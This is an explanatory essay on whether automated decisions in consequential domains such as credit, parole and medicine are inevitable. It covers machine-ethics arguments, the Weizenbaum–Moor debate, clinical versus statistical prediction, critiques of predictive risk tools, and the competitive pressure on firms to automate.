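# Can Automated Decisions in Consequential Matters Be Avoided or Resisted?

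## What does it mean to say that automated decisions are inevitable?

An automated decision is a choice about a person or an event that a computer system makes, or settles in practice, without a human weighing the case. Many such decisions matter little, but those in consequential domains can seriously affect someone's life, liberty, health, income or rights. The usual examples of these domains are credit, welfare, employment, medical care, bail and the use of force. Since the early 2000s, a number of philosophers and computer scientists have argued that machines will come to make consequential decisions despite any objections, and that people must therefore teach the machines ethics. Their opponents regard the spread of automated decisions as a series of choices, each of which somebody could refuse. Much of the dispute is about the word "inevitable", which writers do not always use in the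 same sense.

Ordinary cases show the difference between a decision that a machine makes and one that it only informs. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes how the philosopher Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and first tried a particular credit card near the Pacific coast. The fuel pump rejected it. At a second station, the pump displayed a message telling him to hand the card to the cashier, but he called the number on the back instead. The card company's central computer had classed the purchase as suspicious, because it was almost 2,000 miles from his home with no trail of purchases leading there, and had automatically flagged the account. An employee listened to his story and removed the flag.

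The refusal at the pump was an automated decision because, on this account, nobody at the company considered whether the man with the card was a thief. The company had delegated the matter, giving a machine the authority to settle something a human used to settle. People still handled appeals by telephone. This was a form of human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can review, correct or overrule a machine's output.

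If the computer had only put a warning on the employee's screen and left her to allow or refuse the purchase, it would have been decision support, a system that informs or advises a human whose job is to decide. Corti, a program that analyzes emergency calls, works this way. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) describes how the software relates a caller's breathing and speech to the risk of a heart attack, which the operator considers when deciding what to do. Decision support can become automated decision-making in practice without anyone choosing to change it, because people show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. An employee who refuses every purchase that carries a warning is in effect letting the computer decide.

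Allen and his co-authors concede that a tank of fuel is not a major moral matter, but they ask how people would feel if an automated medical system denied someone they loved a life-saving operation.

### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically or reason about ethics, whereas computer ethics concerns what people do with their computers. The term seems to go back to *A Question of Responsibility*, a magazine article by the science writer Mitchell Waldrop (1987). The article begins with the robot stories of Isaac Asimov, who had tired of tales in which robots destroy their creators and so imagined robots with three laws imprinted in their brains: a robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey humans, unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself, unless that breaks either of the others. Waldrop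 argued that intelligent machines would carry values and assumptions whether or not their programmers intended it, and that people should think about those values openly.

For almost two decades little came of the suggestion. Then in 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on machine ethics. The published papers (AAAI 2005) include a plan for a mobile robot based on utilitarianism (the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being), a proposal to mechanise deontic logic (the formal logic of duty and permission), and an essay on Asimov's laws. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, reported on the symposium in *The status of machine ethics* (2007) and said the ultimate goal was to create an ethical machine.

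*Moral Machines* (2009), by Allen and the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach, brought the subject to a general audience. It is about artificial moral agents, machines that make and act on moral judgments without real-time human input. According to Peter Danielson's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wallach and Allen ask whether the world needs such agents, whether people want computers making moral decisions, and how engineers and philosophers should design them. Most of the book is about design. They ask only for what they call functional morality, which means that the machine monitors and regulates its behaviour in light of the harms it may cause or the duties it may neglect, and does not need to be conscious. Danielson thought the framework excellent on the whole, but he objected to their emphasis on independence from human oversight because it draws attention away from other ways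 of making a powerful machine safe. His example is the lift, in effect a driverless train, which never has to choose whom to run over because its shaft keeps people off the track.

The field of machine ethics has stayed small. A literature search in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) found 49 papers describing 48 machines built or specified with ethical behaviour as their main focus.

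### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Most writers on the subject borrow their vocabulary from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a short 2009 article that restates a scheme he published in 2006. Moor counts software as well as hardware as robots.

An ethical-impact agent is a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. The robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar also qualify, because they reduce the demand for child riders.

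An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Moor's example is the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, checks that the funds are there and often limits daily withdrawals, though nothing in it represents honesty. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate statements from its eight authors. One of them, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas, explains that the program contains rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". The programmers derive these rules from ethical principles, but the program never uses the principles themselves. The computer that flagged Allen's account probably belongs in this class. Its designers wanted to protect cardholders from theft, and nothing in the story suggests that it could weigh that aim against the harm of stranding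 one of them far from home.

An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to make choices. It can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, using Asimov's robots, which consult their laws before they act. He suggested a more realistic system that would distribute aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina. He judged the human relief effort after Katrina dangerously incompetent and thought a machine might decide more fairly whom to help first.

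A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human. Moor doubted that machines would become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, if at all. He recommended that researchers try to build explicit ethical agents, since full agency was too ambitious a goal and implicit agency too modest.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. Tolmeijer and her colleagues complain that he never defines an agent, which leaves it unclear whether an autopilot is one. Scholars still discuss the scheme despite such criticism, and Czyszczoń (2025) has reassessed its value for regulators against the European Union's AI Act. Moor also held that competence to make a decision does not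 settle whether people should use the machine, a question he had raised as early as 1979. Later arguments tend to merge the two issues. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose someone's dinner, and that person might still be right to insist on choosing it herself.

### Four claims in one word

To call something inevitable is to say that it will happen whatever anyone does to stop it, so resistance would fail. Resistance here means any deliberate effort to prevent, limit, withdraw or refuse automated decisions, whether by law, protest, litigation, non-use or refusal to build. Technological determinism is the view that technology in general is inevitable in this sense, because it develops and spreads by its own logic and societies adapt to it. Allen and colleagues show a trace of this view when they write that autonomous systems "are coming whether we like it or not" and add that humans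 have always adapted to their technological products. But a claim of inevitability must specify what is inevitable, and the literature contains at least four candidates.

The most modest claim is that the technology will exist. Erica Neely, another of the 2019 paper's eight authors, bases this claim on human nature. She thinks people tend to build things first and ask later whether they should have, and that their curiosity about the mind will lead them to build true artificial intelligence whether or not it is a good idea.

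A further claim is that organisations will use the technology in consequential domains. A working system can stay in the laboratory, or a hospital may decline to buy it, so this claim needs evidence of adoption. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, for example, cite industry figures showing that sales of professional service robots rose from 32,939 in 2014 to 41,060 in 2015, and that sales of medical robots rose by 7 per cent. Both are critics of machine ethics, but they accept that robots are entering hospitals and armies.

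A machine can work where consequential decisions are made without making the decisions itself, as Corti does on calls where a life may be at stake. The claim that people will delegate such decisions therefore needs a separate argument, and the most common one is speed. Ben Byford, a co-author of the 2019 paper, points to driverless cars and stock-market algorithms, which act faster than any person could consider the matter, and concludes that it is too late to confine machines to decisions without ethical content. Wallach and Allen cite the North American power failure of 2003, when software at power plants started shutdown procedures and left almost no time for anyone to intervene. The philosopher Fabio Fossa is more careful. He observes in Poulsen and colleagues that a human decision to delegate always comes first and that people could forbid it, but he thinks it naive to expect purely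 moral considerations to govern that decision. His argument suggests that delegation is likely, but not that it is inevitable.

The remaining claim is that the machines will need moral reasoning. Moor writes that "robot ethics simply cannot be avoided", because machines are becoming more autonomous and armed drones already operate where civilians live. Fossa makes a conditional version of the claim, that if a task calls for moral agency when a human does it, then whoever hands the whole task to a machine also hands over a moral role. Danielson's lift shows that engineers can sometimes change the task instead. Even if machines are certain to need ethical competence, it does not follow that anyone will manage to supply it.

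The leading defenders of machine ethics do not defend the same claim about inevitability. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote Allen and Wallach as writing that artificial moral agents are "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable", and Wallach alone as writing that robots able to make moral decisions "will become a technological necessity". The first remark treats the moral machine itself as inevitable. The 2006 article also calls the design of such agents "necessary and inevitable", but adds that if there turn out to be clear limits on people's ability to develop or manage them, people should rely less on autonomous systems and intervene more. Allen did not think such machines were near either, writing in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) that the prospect of machines that can follow moral principles "seems as remote today as the word 'robot' is old".

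The Andersons, by contrast, call the need for machine ethics inevitable. In their part of the 2019 paper, they explain that they foresaw the development of machines that function autonomously and whose actions are ethically significant, and that such machines create this need. They do not predict that machines will take over every decision, and they recommend keeping humans in the loop in some cases, such as when people disagree about the ethics.

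Their co-authors' views vary more widely. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, denies that artificial moral agents are inevitable, but he expects the worldwide shortage of carers to make them necessary in healthcare. Rosas thinks such agents will be inevitable only once machines can learn and reason about facts in any domain and the labour market requires them to move about freely. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, but he thinks implicit ones are, and welcomes them. When he wrote, the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes.

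### The argument in steps

The inevitability argument holds that machines will make ethically consequential decisions anyway, so people should give them ethical competence. Its defenders tend to leave some of it unstated. The version below combines what Moor, the Andersons, and Allen and his co-authors say.

1. Engineers will build machines that act without a human directing each step.
2. Organisations will use these machines in consequential domains.
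3. In those domains people will leave some ethically significant decisions to the machines.
4. Designers cannot foresee every situation in which such a machine will have to act.
5. A machine that makes ethically significant decisions in unforeseen situations will do avoidable harm unless it can weigh ethical considerations for itself.
6. So there will be machines that do avoidable harm unless they have this ability.
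7. So people should give machines this ability.

Anderson and Anderson give the reason to expect delegation in *Machine Ethics*, the volume that grew out of the 2005 symposium. They argue that humans could not "micromanage" the machines without losing the benefit of being replaced by them. Allen and colleagues are the best source on the limits of foresight. They describe how hundreds of engineers in different companies contribute parts to one system, so that no single person or group may fully grasp how it will respond to new inputs. The fifth step also draws on their point that an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but this does not protect the people it injures.

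The first six lines describe what will happen and what would follow from it, but the seventh is a recommendation. A forecast that a river will flood gives a town a reason to raise the banks only if we assume that flooded houses are bad, that higher banks would keep the water out, and that the work will not send more water down the valley. It gives nobody a reason to want the flood. Poulsen, who works in the field, rejects the idea that people should develop explicit ethical agents because they are inevitable, and bases his own case on their usefulness to patients.

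The recommendation follows from the forecast only with a further premise, roughly that if machines will make consequential decisions whatever anyone does, people ought to equip them to decide well, provided that doing so does not itself lead to more harmful delegation or displace a better remedy. The proviso is the part most open to dispute. In the 2006 article, Allen and his co-authors expected that a capacity for moral decision-making would let companies deploy machines in "contexts that might otherwise be considered too risky", and they counted this as an advantage. If they were right about the effect, machines will come to make some decisions that people would have kept for themselves had nobody built the ethical competence.

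## Why should some decisions be kept from machines, and what would that cost?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought people should keep some decisions for themselves however well a machine might make them. In 1966 he had created ELIZA, an early chatbot, and he was troubled that users believed the computer was intelligent. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the passage in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes even arrive at "correct" ones. He writes that they still should not be given such tasks, because they would always decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

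Weizenbaum also argues, more cautiously, that because nobody now has a way of making computers wise, nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom. This argument would lapse if someone found a way, but his objection to the bases on which machines decide would remain. Both arguments rest on a contrast between judgment and calculation. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he held that deciding is a computation that somebody could eventually program, while choosing requires judgment, which can take in emotions and other things that nobody can express in numbers.

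John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, reviewed the book harshly. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy had misread it. Weizenbaum had claimed that a computer gets its experience of the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must stay alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs. He had set no upper bound on how intelligent a computer could become.

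McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what patients lost in exchange. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects. Similarly, he thought that many surgeons, after years of seeing patients as things to cut and sew, end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. His fear is partly a testable prediction about how the therapy would affect people, but in his reply he offered no evidence for it beyond the comparison with surgeons.

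### Moor's answer

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, took up Weizenbaum's claim. He first had to show that computers make decisions. In a narrow sense, to decide is only to select a course of action, which a tossed coin can do. In a broad sense, it includes finding the options and weighing them, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program did. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions by weighted features of the board, and adjusted the weights with experience until it beat a champion. Moor rejected the objection that people merely use the computer to decide, because people also use a president to make decisions, and nobody concludes that the president decides nothing.

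Moor thought that how well computers decide is an empirical question, and that the answer may differ from one activity to another. In 1958 the researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that machines would soon handle the full range of problems that human minds do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. Moor thought that neither side had the evidence for its claim.

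The right evidence of competence depends on the decision. Some decisions have clear standards, so anyone can tell afterwards whether they were correct. A bettor, for example, can be judged by how often he picks winning horses, whatever his reasons. Other decisions, such as a professor's grades, have fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many grades were "correct", so a critic has to examine her justifications for individual grades. Moor's example of a computer whose justifications could be examined was MYCIN, which advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. It worked from more than 200 rules and could explain why it wanted a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable, though even experts disagreed about the correct therapy in some cases.

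Judges and psychiatrists also work under fuzzy standards, so Moor suggests examining the justifications a computer could give for its sentences or diagnoses. It could conceivably offer detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Moor argues that Weizenbaum has not shown that the "bases" of a computer's decisions must always be unacceptable, whether the word refers to these justifications or to the machine's internal workings. He thinks Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician from outside a community may treat its sick better than anyone inside it, and a computer may be good at choosing drugs for infections even though it never has one. By the same standard, "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer.

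Moor's test has a weakness, though. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules as its advice, but another system could produce its explanations separately and give a court excellent reasons that played no part in its decision.

Moor considers three rules that might limit what people hand over even to a competent computer, and raises an objection to each. The first would keep computers from making any decision that humans want to make. This has some appeal, since a computer that decided which shoe you put on first would only be a nuisance, however competent it was. But patients might want to make medical decisions that a computer could make far better, and if many lives depended on the difference, Moor sees a powerful moral argument for letting the computer decide. The second rule would keep computers from making any decision that humans make more competently. When the work is dangerous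 or very dull, as on a long space voyage, it may be better to accept somewhat worse decisions than to make a person endure the job. The third rule, that humans must always be able to override the computer, seems the most reasonable. But Moor imagines a case in which computers drive cars with far fewer deaths and accidents soar whenever people take over, so everyone would be safer without the override.

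These cases are hypothetical and show only that each rule could have exceptions. A health ministry might still be right to adopt one of the rules, because it cannot examine every case in advance and will sometimes overrate a machine.

Moor himself thinks people should treat computer decision-making as an instrument and use it where it serves their goals better. His one prohibition is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which take priority, since we would have no further goals by which to judge the result. He admits that this rules out very little, because people seldom change their basic goals. He puts more weight on responsibility. Nobody can sue a computer, so people have a continuing duty to ask how its competence has been demonstrated and why it is better than a human in the particular situation. He expected economic incentives to discourage them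 from asking.

Part of Weizenbaum's case fits this scheme. If machine therapy did teach patients to see themselves as objects, Moor would have to count that among its consequences. Their real disagreement is over whether a machine's decision could be wrong even when it is competent and does no harm.

### Can anyone fence off the values?

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Deborah Johnson (2025) argues that the prohibition in Moor's 1979 paper is impossible to follow because values are intertwined with computer decision-making. In her view, people cannot hand decisions to computers without also handing over values.

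An example from the philosopher Christine Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) helps Johnson's case. A bank wants software to judge who is creditworthy. The bank may care more about avoiding borrowers who default than about being right as often as possible, and so accept a system that turns away many people who would have repaid. This puts the bank's money ahead of those people's access to credit, and the software applies that priority to every applicant.

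Moor could reply that the bank set the priority and the computer only applied it. This is a good answer when somebody did set it. But if the designers just choose the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes, they treat refusing a good borrower and accepting a bad one as equally serious errors, perhaps without noticing that they have made a choice.

One might try to repair Moor's line by asking who sets the rule. In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) separates original decisions, which require independent thinking, from derivative ones, which carry out original decisions. A sport's governing body makes original decisions about the rules, and the referee makes derivative ones. If a nurse follows hospital guidelines and places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting, any blame belongs to whoever wrote the guidelines.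 Alrawashdeh would let computers make derivative decisions, provided that each can be traced to a person who accepts responsibility for it.

That proviso is harder to meet than it sounds. A contributor to the American Philosophical Association's blog (2023) explains that it is difficult to make a clear case against any particular party, though it is tempting to blame the institution that installed a system or the engineers who built it. Philosophers call this difficulty the responsibility gap.

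Alrawashdeh also counts a judge's decisions as derivative, because judges implement existing laws. Her distinction would therefore let computers take over the work that Weizenbaum most wanted to protect. The legal scholar Norman Spaulding, whom Susienka quotes, denies that applying the law is so mechanical. He thinks that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. If he is right, a judge who seems only to apply a rule sometimes makes an original decision, and nobody can tell beforehand when this will happen. Alrawashdeh acknowledges that the boundary between original and derivative decisions is often blurry.

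Moor's prohibition therefore makes more sense as a duty on people than as a list of decisions to withhold from machines. Under that duty, people would have to find the value choices inside a system and answer for them before using it.

### What refusal costs

Keeping a decision from a machine leaves it with a person, and people make mistakes too. Researchers have been comparing the two since the 1920s. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) reviews their results and tries to explain them.

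In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl defined the comparison as one between an expert's informal judgment and a formula based on how often things have happened in the past. Both had to use the same information to predict which of a few possible outcomes would occur, such as whether a prisoner being considered for parole would commit another crime.

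The oldest study he found was about parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board and listed 21 factors, such as a man's age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended, whereas 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points reoffended. Burgess then compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men who had come before the board. He predicted success for anyone with ten points or more.

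| | Correct when predicting that a man would keep parole | Correct when predicting that a man would violate parole |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's formula | 86% | 51% |

The formula did about as well as the better psychiatrist in each column, and a different psychiatrist was better in each. It also classified every man, while the psychiatrists could class a prisoner as uncertain. But about half of the men it marked as likely violators did not violate parole, so a board that followed it strictly would have kept about one of these men in prison for every violator it stopped.

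Later reviews found similar results. In 2000, Grove and colleagues examined 136 comparisons between mechanical methods and experts. The mechanical method was better by at least about five percentage points in 46 per cent of them, the two were within about five points in 48 per cent, and the experts were substantially better in fewer than 6 per cent. Where the mechanical method was better, the margin was often large. A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 comparisons, of which 52 per cent favoured statistical methods and 10 per cent the experts.

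Recht thinks that this result follows almost automatically from the way researchers keep score. Take all the people whose recorded information is identical, and let q be the share of them who go on to reoffend. A forecaster who sees only that information must give each of them the same probability, p. Suppose the judge of the contest uses the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), so that lower is better. The group's average score is then

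q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is lowest when p equals q. If three men in ten with a certain record reoffend, the best forecast for each of them is 30 per cent. No insight into any one man can improve on that figure unless it adds information to the record. Other ways of scoring give other best answers, but each depends only on the group's rate and the scoring rule. The rate in past cases is the natural estimate of the rate in future ones, so a formula that counts past cases is hard to beat if the future resembles the past.

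Meehl expected experts to object that they can spot exceptions a table misses, and he did not deny it. If a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, and this Friday he has a broken leg, any sensible person will ignore the table. But Meehl argued that we should check how often experts are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception, and ignore them if the table still does better.

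Keeping decisions from machines would sacrifice more than accuracy. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticize machine prediction in *Against Predictive Optimization*, but they grant that human judgment is noisy, expensive and biased, and that people can make decisions without clearly stating their goals. Defenders of algorithms add that a biased program is easier to correct than a biased person. Burgess wanted a more liberal parole system and hoped his formula would be fairer and less political than the board's discretion.

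People may lose much less by refusing a particular product than these studies suggest. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no knowledge of criminal justice predicted as accurately as COMPAS, and a simple model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which uses 137.

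A tool can also perform worse outside the place where it was developed. In 2017 Epic, a healthcare technology company, released a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The company claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a study published in 2021 found 0.63. AUC is the chance that the program scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so random guessing would get 0.5.

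Differences between the places where a bail tool was developed and those where it is used have put people in jail. The makers of the Public Safety Assessment, which advises courts on release before trial, built it from 1.5 million cases in 300 American jurisdictions. According to the project website of Wang and colleagues, violent reoffending in some of the places that use the tool is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The tool's thresholds are therefore badly wrong there, and courts detain too many people. Recht adds that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades, although they lose their value within years.

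A hospital or court should therefore compare its own staff with the actual tool, on its own cases, before it says what it would lose by refusing the tool. None of this justifies relying on unaided judgment in general.

### A person to bear the weight

Susienka thinks defendants would lose something even if a machine sentenced them exactly as the best judges would. She starts from relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judge and defendant or doctor and patient. People in these relationships are entitled to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect we owe others simply because they are human moral agents.

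She argues that when a decision may deprive someone of liberty or a life-saving treatment, this respect requires a person to bear the decision's moral weight. That person must endorse the decision as right for this individual, knowing how it will affect that individual's life. In her view, a machine cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share our vulnerability. An official who merely reports the machine's conclusion has not done it either. She adds that officials who hand over such decisions degrade their own dignity, because they stop exercising their moral capacities.

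Part of this argument seems weak to me only if one forgets how judges and doctors learn, so it helps to state it exactly.

She writes that a person deserves a judgment about her own case, and that we can learn nothing about any individual from probability. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar complaint in 1942. He said that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because the pattern of his own life will determine whether he does. Recht counters with a reply that the epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave in 1952. If every patient is unique, a doctor can learn nothing from past patients and has no basis for treating anyone. Similarly, a judge who considers a defendant individually still draws on the defendants she has seen before.

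This reply does not refute the claim about recognition, but a human decision does not guarantee recognition. Weizenbaum's surgeons were human, and a judge with a long list of cases may barely look at the defendant. Defendants also care about things besides recognition. Susienka allows that someone from a country with a history of unequal justice might prefer a machine, and she would not forbid it. She also accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option, all things considered. She wants people to be clear about what they give up, and she thinks public deliberation should settle where there is a right to a human decision.

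Her argument applies best where someone already has a duty of care. It gives less reason to object to the computer that refused Colin Allen's credit card, since nobody at the card company owed him the kind of care a doctor owes a patient.

### Sorting people by prediction

Wang and colleagues object to a narrower class of systems, which they call "predictive optimization." In these systems, software learns from past data to predict a future event in someone's life, and an institution uses that prediction to make a decision about the person. A college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades is using predictive optimization. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score is not, and neither is one whose software imitates its past admissions officers.

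Their opening example is an imaginary state, West Dakota, which drops its minimum driving age and instead licenses anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood predict risk, so poorer teenagers are less likely to get a licence, and some families move house to improve their children's scores. Licensed drivers start to see themselves as safe and take more risks. Anyone refused a licence can appeal, but isn't given an explanation to challenge.

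The authors reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of such systems and studied eight closely. They identify seven recurring flaws. One is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A university may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring will not keep her if she is leaving to move to another city. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a court sets higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, and the higher bail makes reoffending more likely.

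Another flaw is that developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they have to predict something else. Optum, a health company, wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but its software predicted their healthcare costs. Patients with poor access to care may cost little even when they are very ill. Courts have the same problem because nobody can observe all crime, and the data record arrests instead.

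Some of the unfairness is mathematical. Suppose a risk score is calibrated, so that a given score means the same chance of reoffending in two groups. If the groups reoffend at different rates, the score cannot in general also wrongly flag people who would not reoffend at the same rate in both groups, so somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

Wang and colleagues conclude from these flaws that developers should have to show that their tools are not harmful, whereas until now civil society has had to show that they are. An obvious objection is that most of the flaws also affect the people the software would replace. A judge who sets bail by intuition is also making a prediction. She has no better information about unrecorded crime, and her decision can change the defendant's behaviour just as much. If only the software has to be justified, a worse human practice may continue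 just because it is already in use.

Wang and colleagues offer a partial answer, citing research in which well-designed formulas, simple enough to work out by hand, were about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. An institution could debate and publish such a formula and keep much of the advantage that Meehl found. But this would not satisfy Weizenbaum or Susienka, because even if a clerk works out a prisoner's score on paper, nobody has judged the prisoner unless someone also weighs his individual case.

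### Power and the choice not to build

Weizenbaum's objections were also political. According to an essay excerpted in a MetaFilter post, *A Index of the Insanity of Our World* (2023), he believed the computer revolution was really a counter-revolution that strengthened repressive power structures. In his reply to McCarthy, he predicted that governments would use speech recognition to snoop on people. He cited a newspaper report that the US National Security Agency was already using computers to sort intercepted cable and telex messages.

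Automated decisions can shift power even when nobody is spying on people. Recht observes that modern states turn people's lives into simplified data to make decisions about them, and that technology companies profit from helping. As a result, doctors and trial judges have less discretion, although they often consider benefits that the data leave out. Wang and colleagues think that prediction also makes policy look like a discovery about the world rather than someone's decision. Prediction also favours some policies over others. A prediction of who will offend lends itself to locking people up, and officials may then neglect ways of helping defendants turn up in court.

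Moor had noticed how convenient this could be. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer had only listed the 20 per cent of staff with the least seniority.

The best reply is that officials' discretion is also a form of power. Burgess wanted a formula partly because parole boards were political, and a prisoner can argue with a published list of 21 factors more easily than with an official's private impression. But this works only if the list is public and someone can change it, and Wang and colleagues complain that the companies selling predictive tools severely lack transparency. Greater accuracy would not solve this problem, and Weizenbaum feared speech recognition because he expected it to work.

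That is a reason to resist a system before it exists. Wang and colleagues say that developers who cannot answer basic questions about a proposed tool should not be allowed to proceed. Weizenbaum and McCarthy agreed about little else, but both accepted that computers should not do a task that nobody should do. Refusing to build a system for such a task loses nothing of value. Parole is a harder case because someone must decide who goes free, and if engineers decline the work, psychiatrists will still assess the prisoners.

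### Objections that better machines would meet

Some of these objections would no longer apply if the machines improved. If a sepsis program misses too many patients, or a court's risk thresholds come from places with ten times the violence, the makers can in principle correct the fault and show the results. Weizenbaum's point that computers are not yet wise is another such objection. People who resist for these reasons should be ready to say what evidence would change their minds. They could look for it using Moor's two tests, which examine a machine's record and the justifications for its decisions.

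Greater accuracy does not help when the software is predicting the wrong thing. A perfect forecast of arrests would still reflect where the police patrol, and a perfect forecast of who will drop out of university would not tell anyone how to keep them there. The remedy is to predict something else, or to run an experiment on what helps. Wang and colleagues wrote in their 2024 abstract that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", which leaves open the possibility of a system that succeeds on those terms. In the 2023 draft, they had called it presumptively illegitimate.

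The objections from recognition, responsibility and political control would remain even if the machine never made a mistake. Teaching it ethics, the remedy proposed in the inevitability argument, would not answer them either, since a defendant sentenced by a machine would still have no person who had taken responsibility for the sentence. How much weight these objections deserve depends on what people would lose by acting on them. In nearly half of the comparisons that Grove and colleagues collected, the expert and the formula were within about five points of each other. Where the gap is that small, a court gives up little accuracy by keeping the judge, and even a modest concern for dignity could justify doing so. If a machine's diagnoses saved thousands of patients whom doctors would have lost, that concern could justify keeping the doctors only if it outweighed those patients' deaths.

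## Does competition force everyone to automate?

People who call automated decisions inevitable often have competition in mind. They argue that automation can spread even if nobody wants it, because whoever holds out will lose money or security to somebody who does not. For example, a lender that keeps its loan officers may lose customers to a cheaper lender, however much its managers care about recognition and respect. Courts are different, because a court that keeps its judges does not lose its cases to a cheaper court.

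### The pressures on a lender

The simplest pressure to automate is the cost of each decision. A loan officer takes about as long over the thousandth application as over the first, so a lender that doubles its business needs roughly twice as many officers. Software may cost a lot to build, but each additional decision costs very little. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that people need years of training and can't be copied, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night.

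Part of this advantage comes from the law. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for their staff and meet safety standards. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems carry few comparable costs. A government could narrow that gap.

A lender with no rivals could forgo the savings from automating its decisions. But a rival that automates can offer lower rates or answer an applicant within a minute. Kulveit and his co-authors expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly so far that they cannot compete at all. Oversight puts these firms at a disadvantage because having a person study every application brings back the wages and delay that the software removed.

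Decision support can also gradually turn into delegation. Imagine a lender that first shows its officers a risk score. The officers nearly always agree with the very good scores, so the lender lets the software approve those applications alone. Next it lets the software refuse the very bad ones, and eventually an officer sees only the applicants who complain. Each step is a small change to a system that already seems to work, but because of automation bias, the officers' agreement is weaker evidence of the scores' accuracy than it appears.

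A lender that has automated its loan decisions may find it hard to go back. Officers who no longer judge applications lose the skill or leave, and managers see no reason to train replacements. Kulveit and his co-authors describe an early form of this, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect machines to take over a task, firms and workers stop investing in the skill, even if no machine can do the job yet. Rebuilding the loan department would cost the lender money that its rivals would not have to spend.

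### An invented example

An example with invented figures shows how these pressures can push firms to automate even when they would all prefer not to. Two lenders share a market. The table gives one lender's yearly profit, in millions, for each combination of their choices. The same figures apply to the other lender.

| | Rival keeps human decisions | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Lender keeps human decisions | 10 | 4 |
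| Lender automates | 14 | 7 |

If the rival keeps human decisions, the lender earns 14 by automating and 10 by not automating. If the rival automates, the lender earns 7 by automating and 4 by not automating. Automating therefore earns more whatever the rival does. Since the rival can reason the same way, both automate and earn 7, though both would have preferred the 10 they had before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

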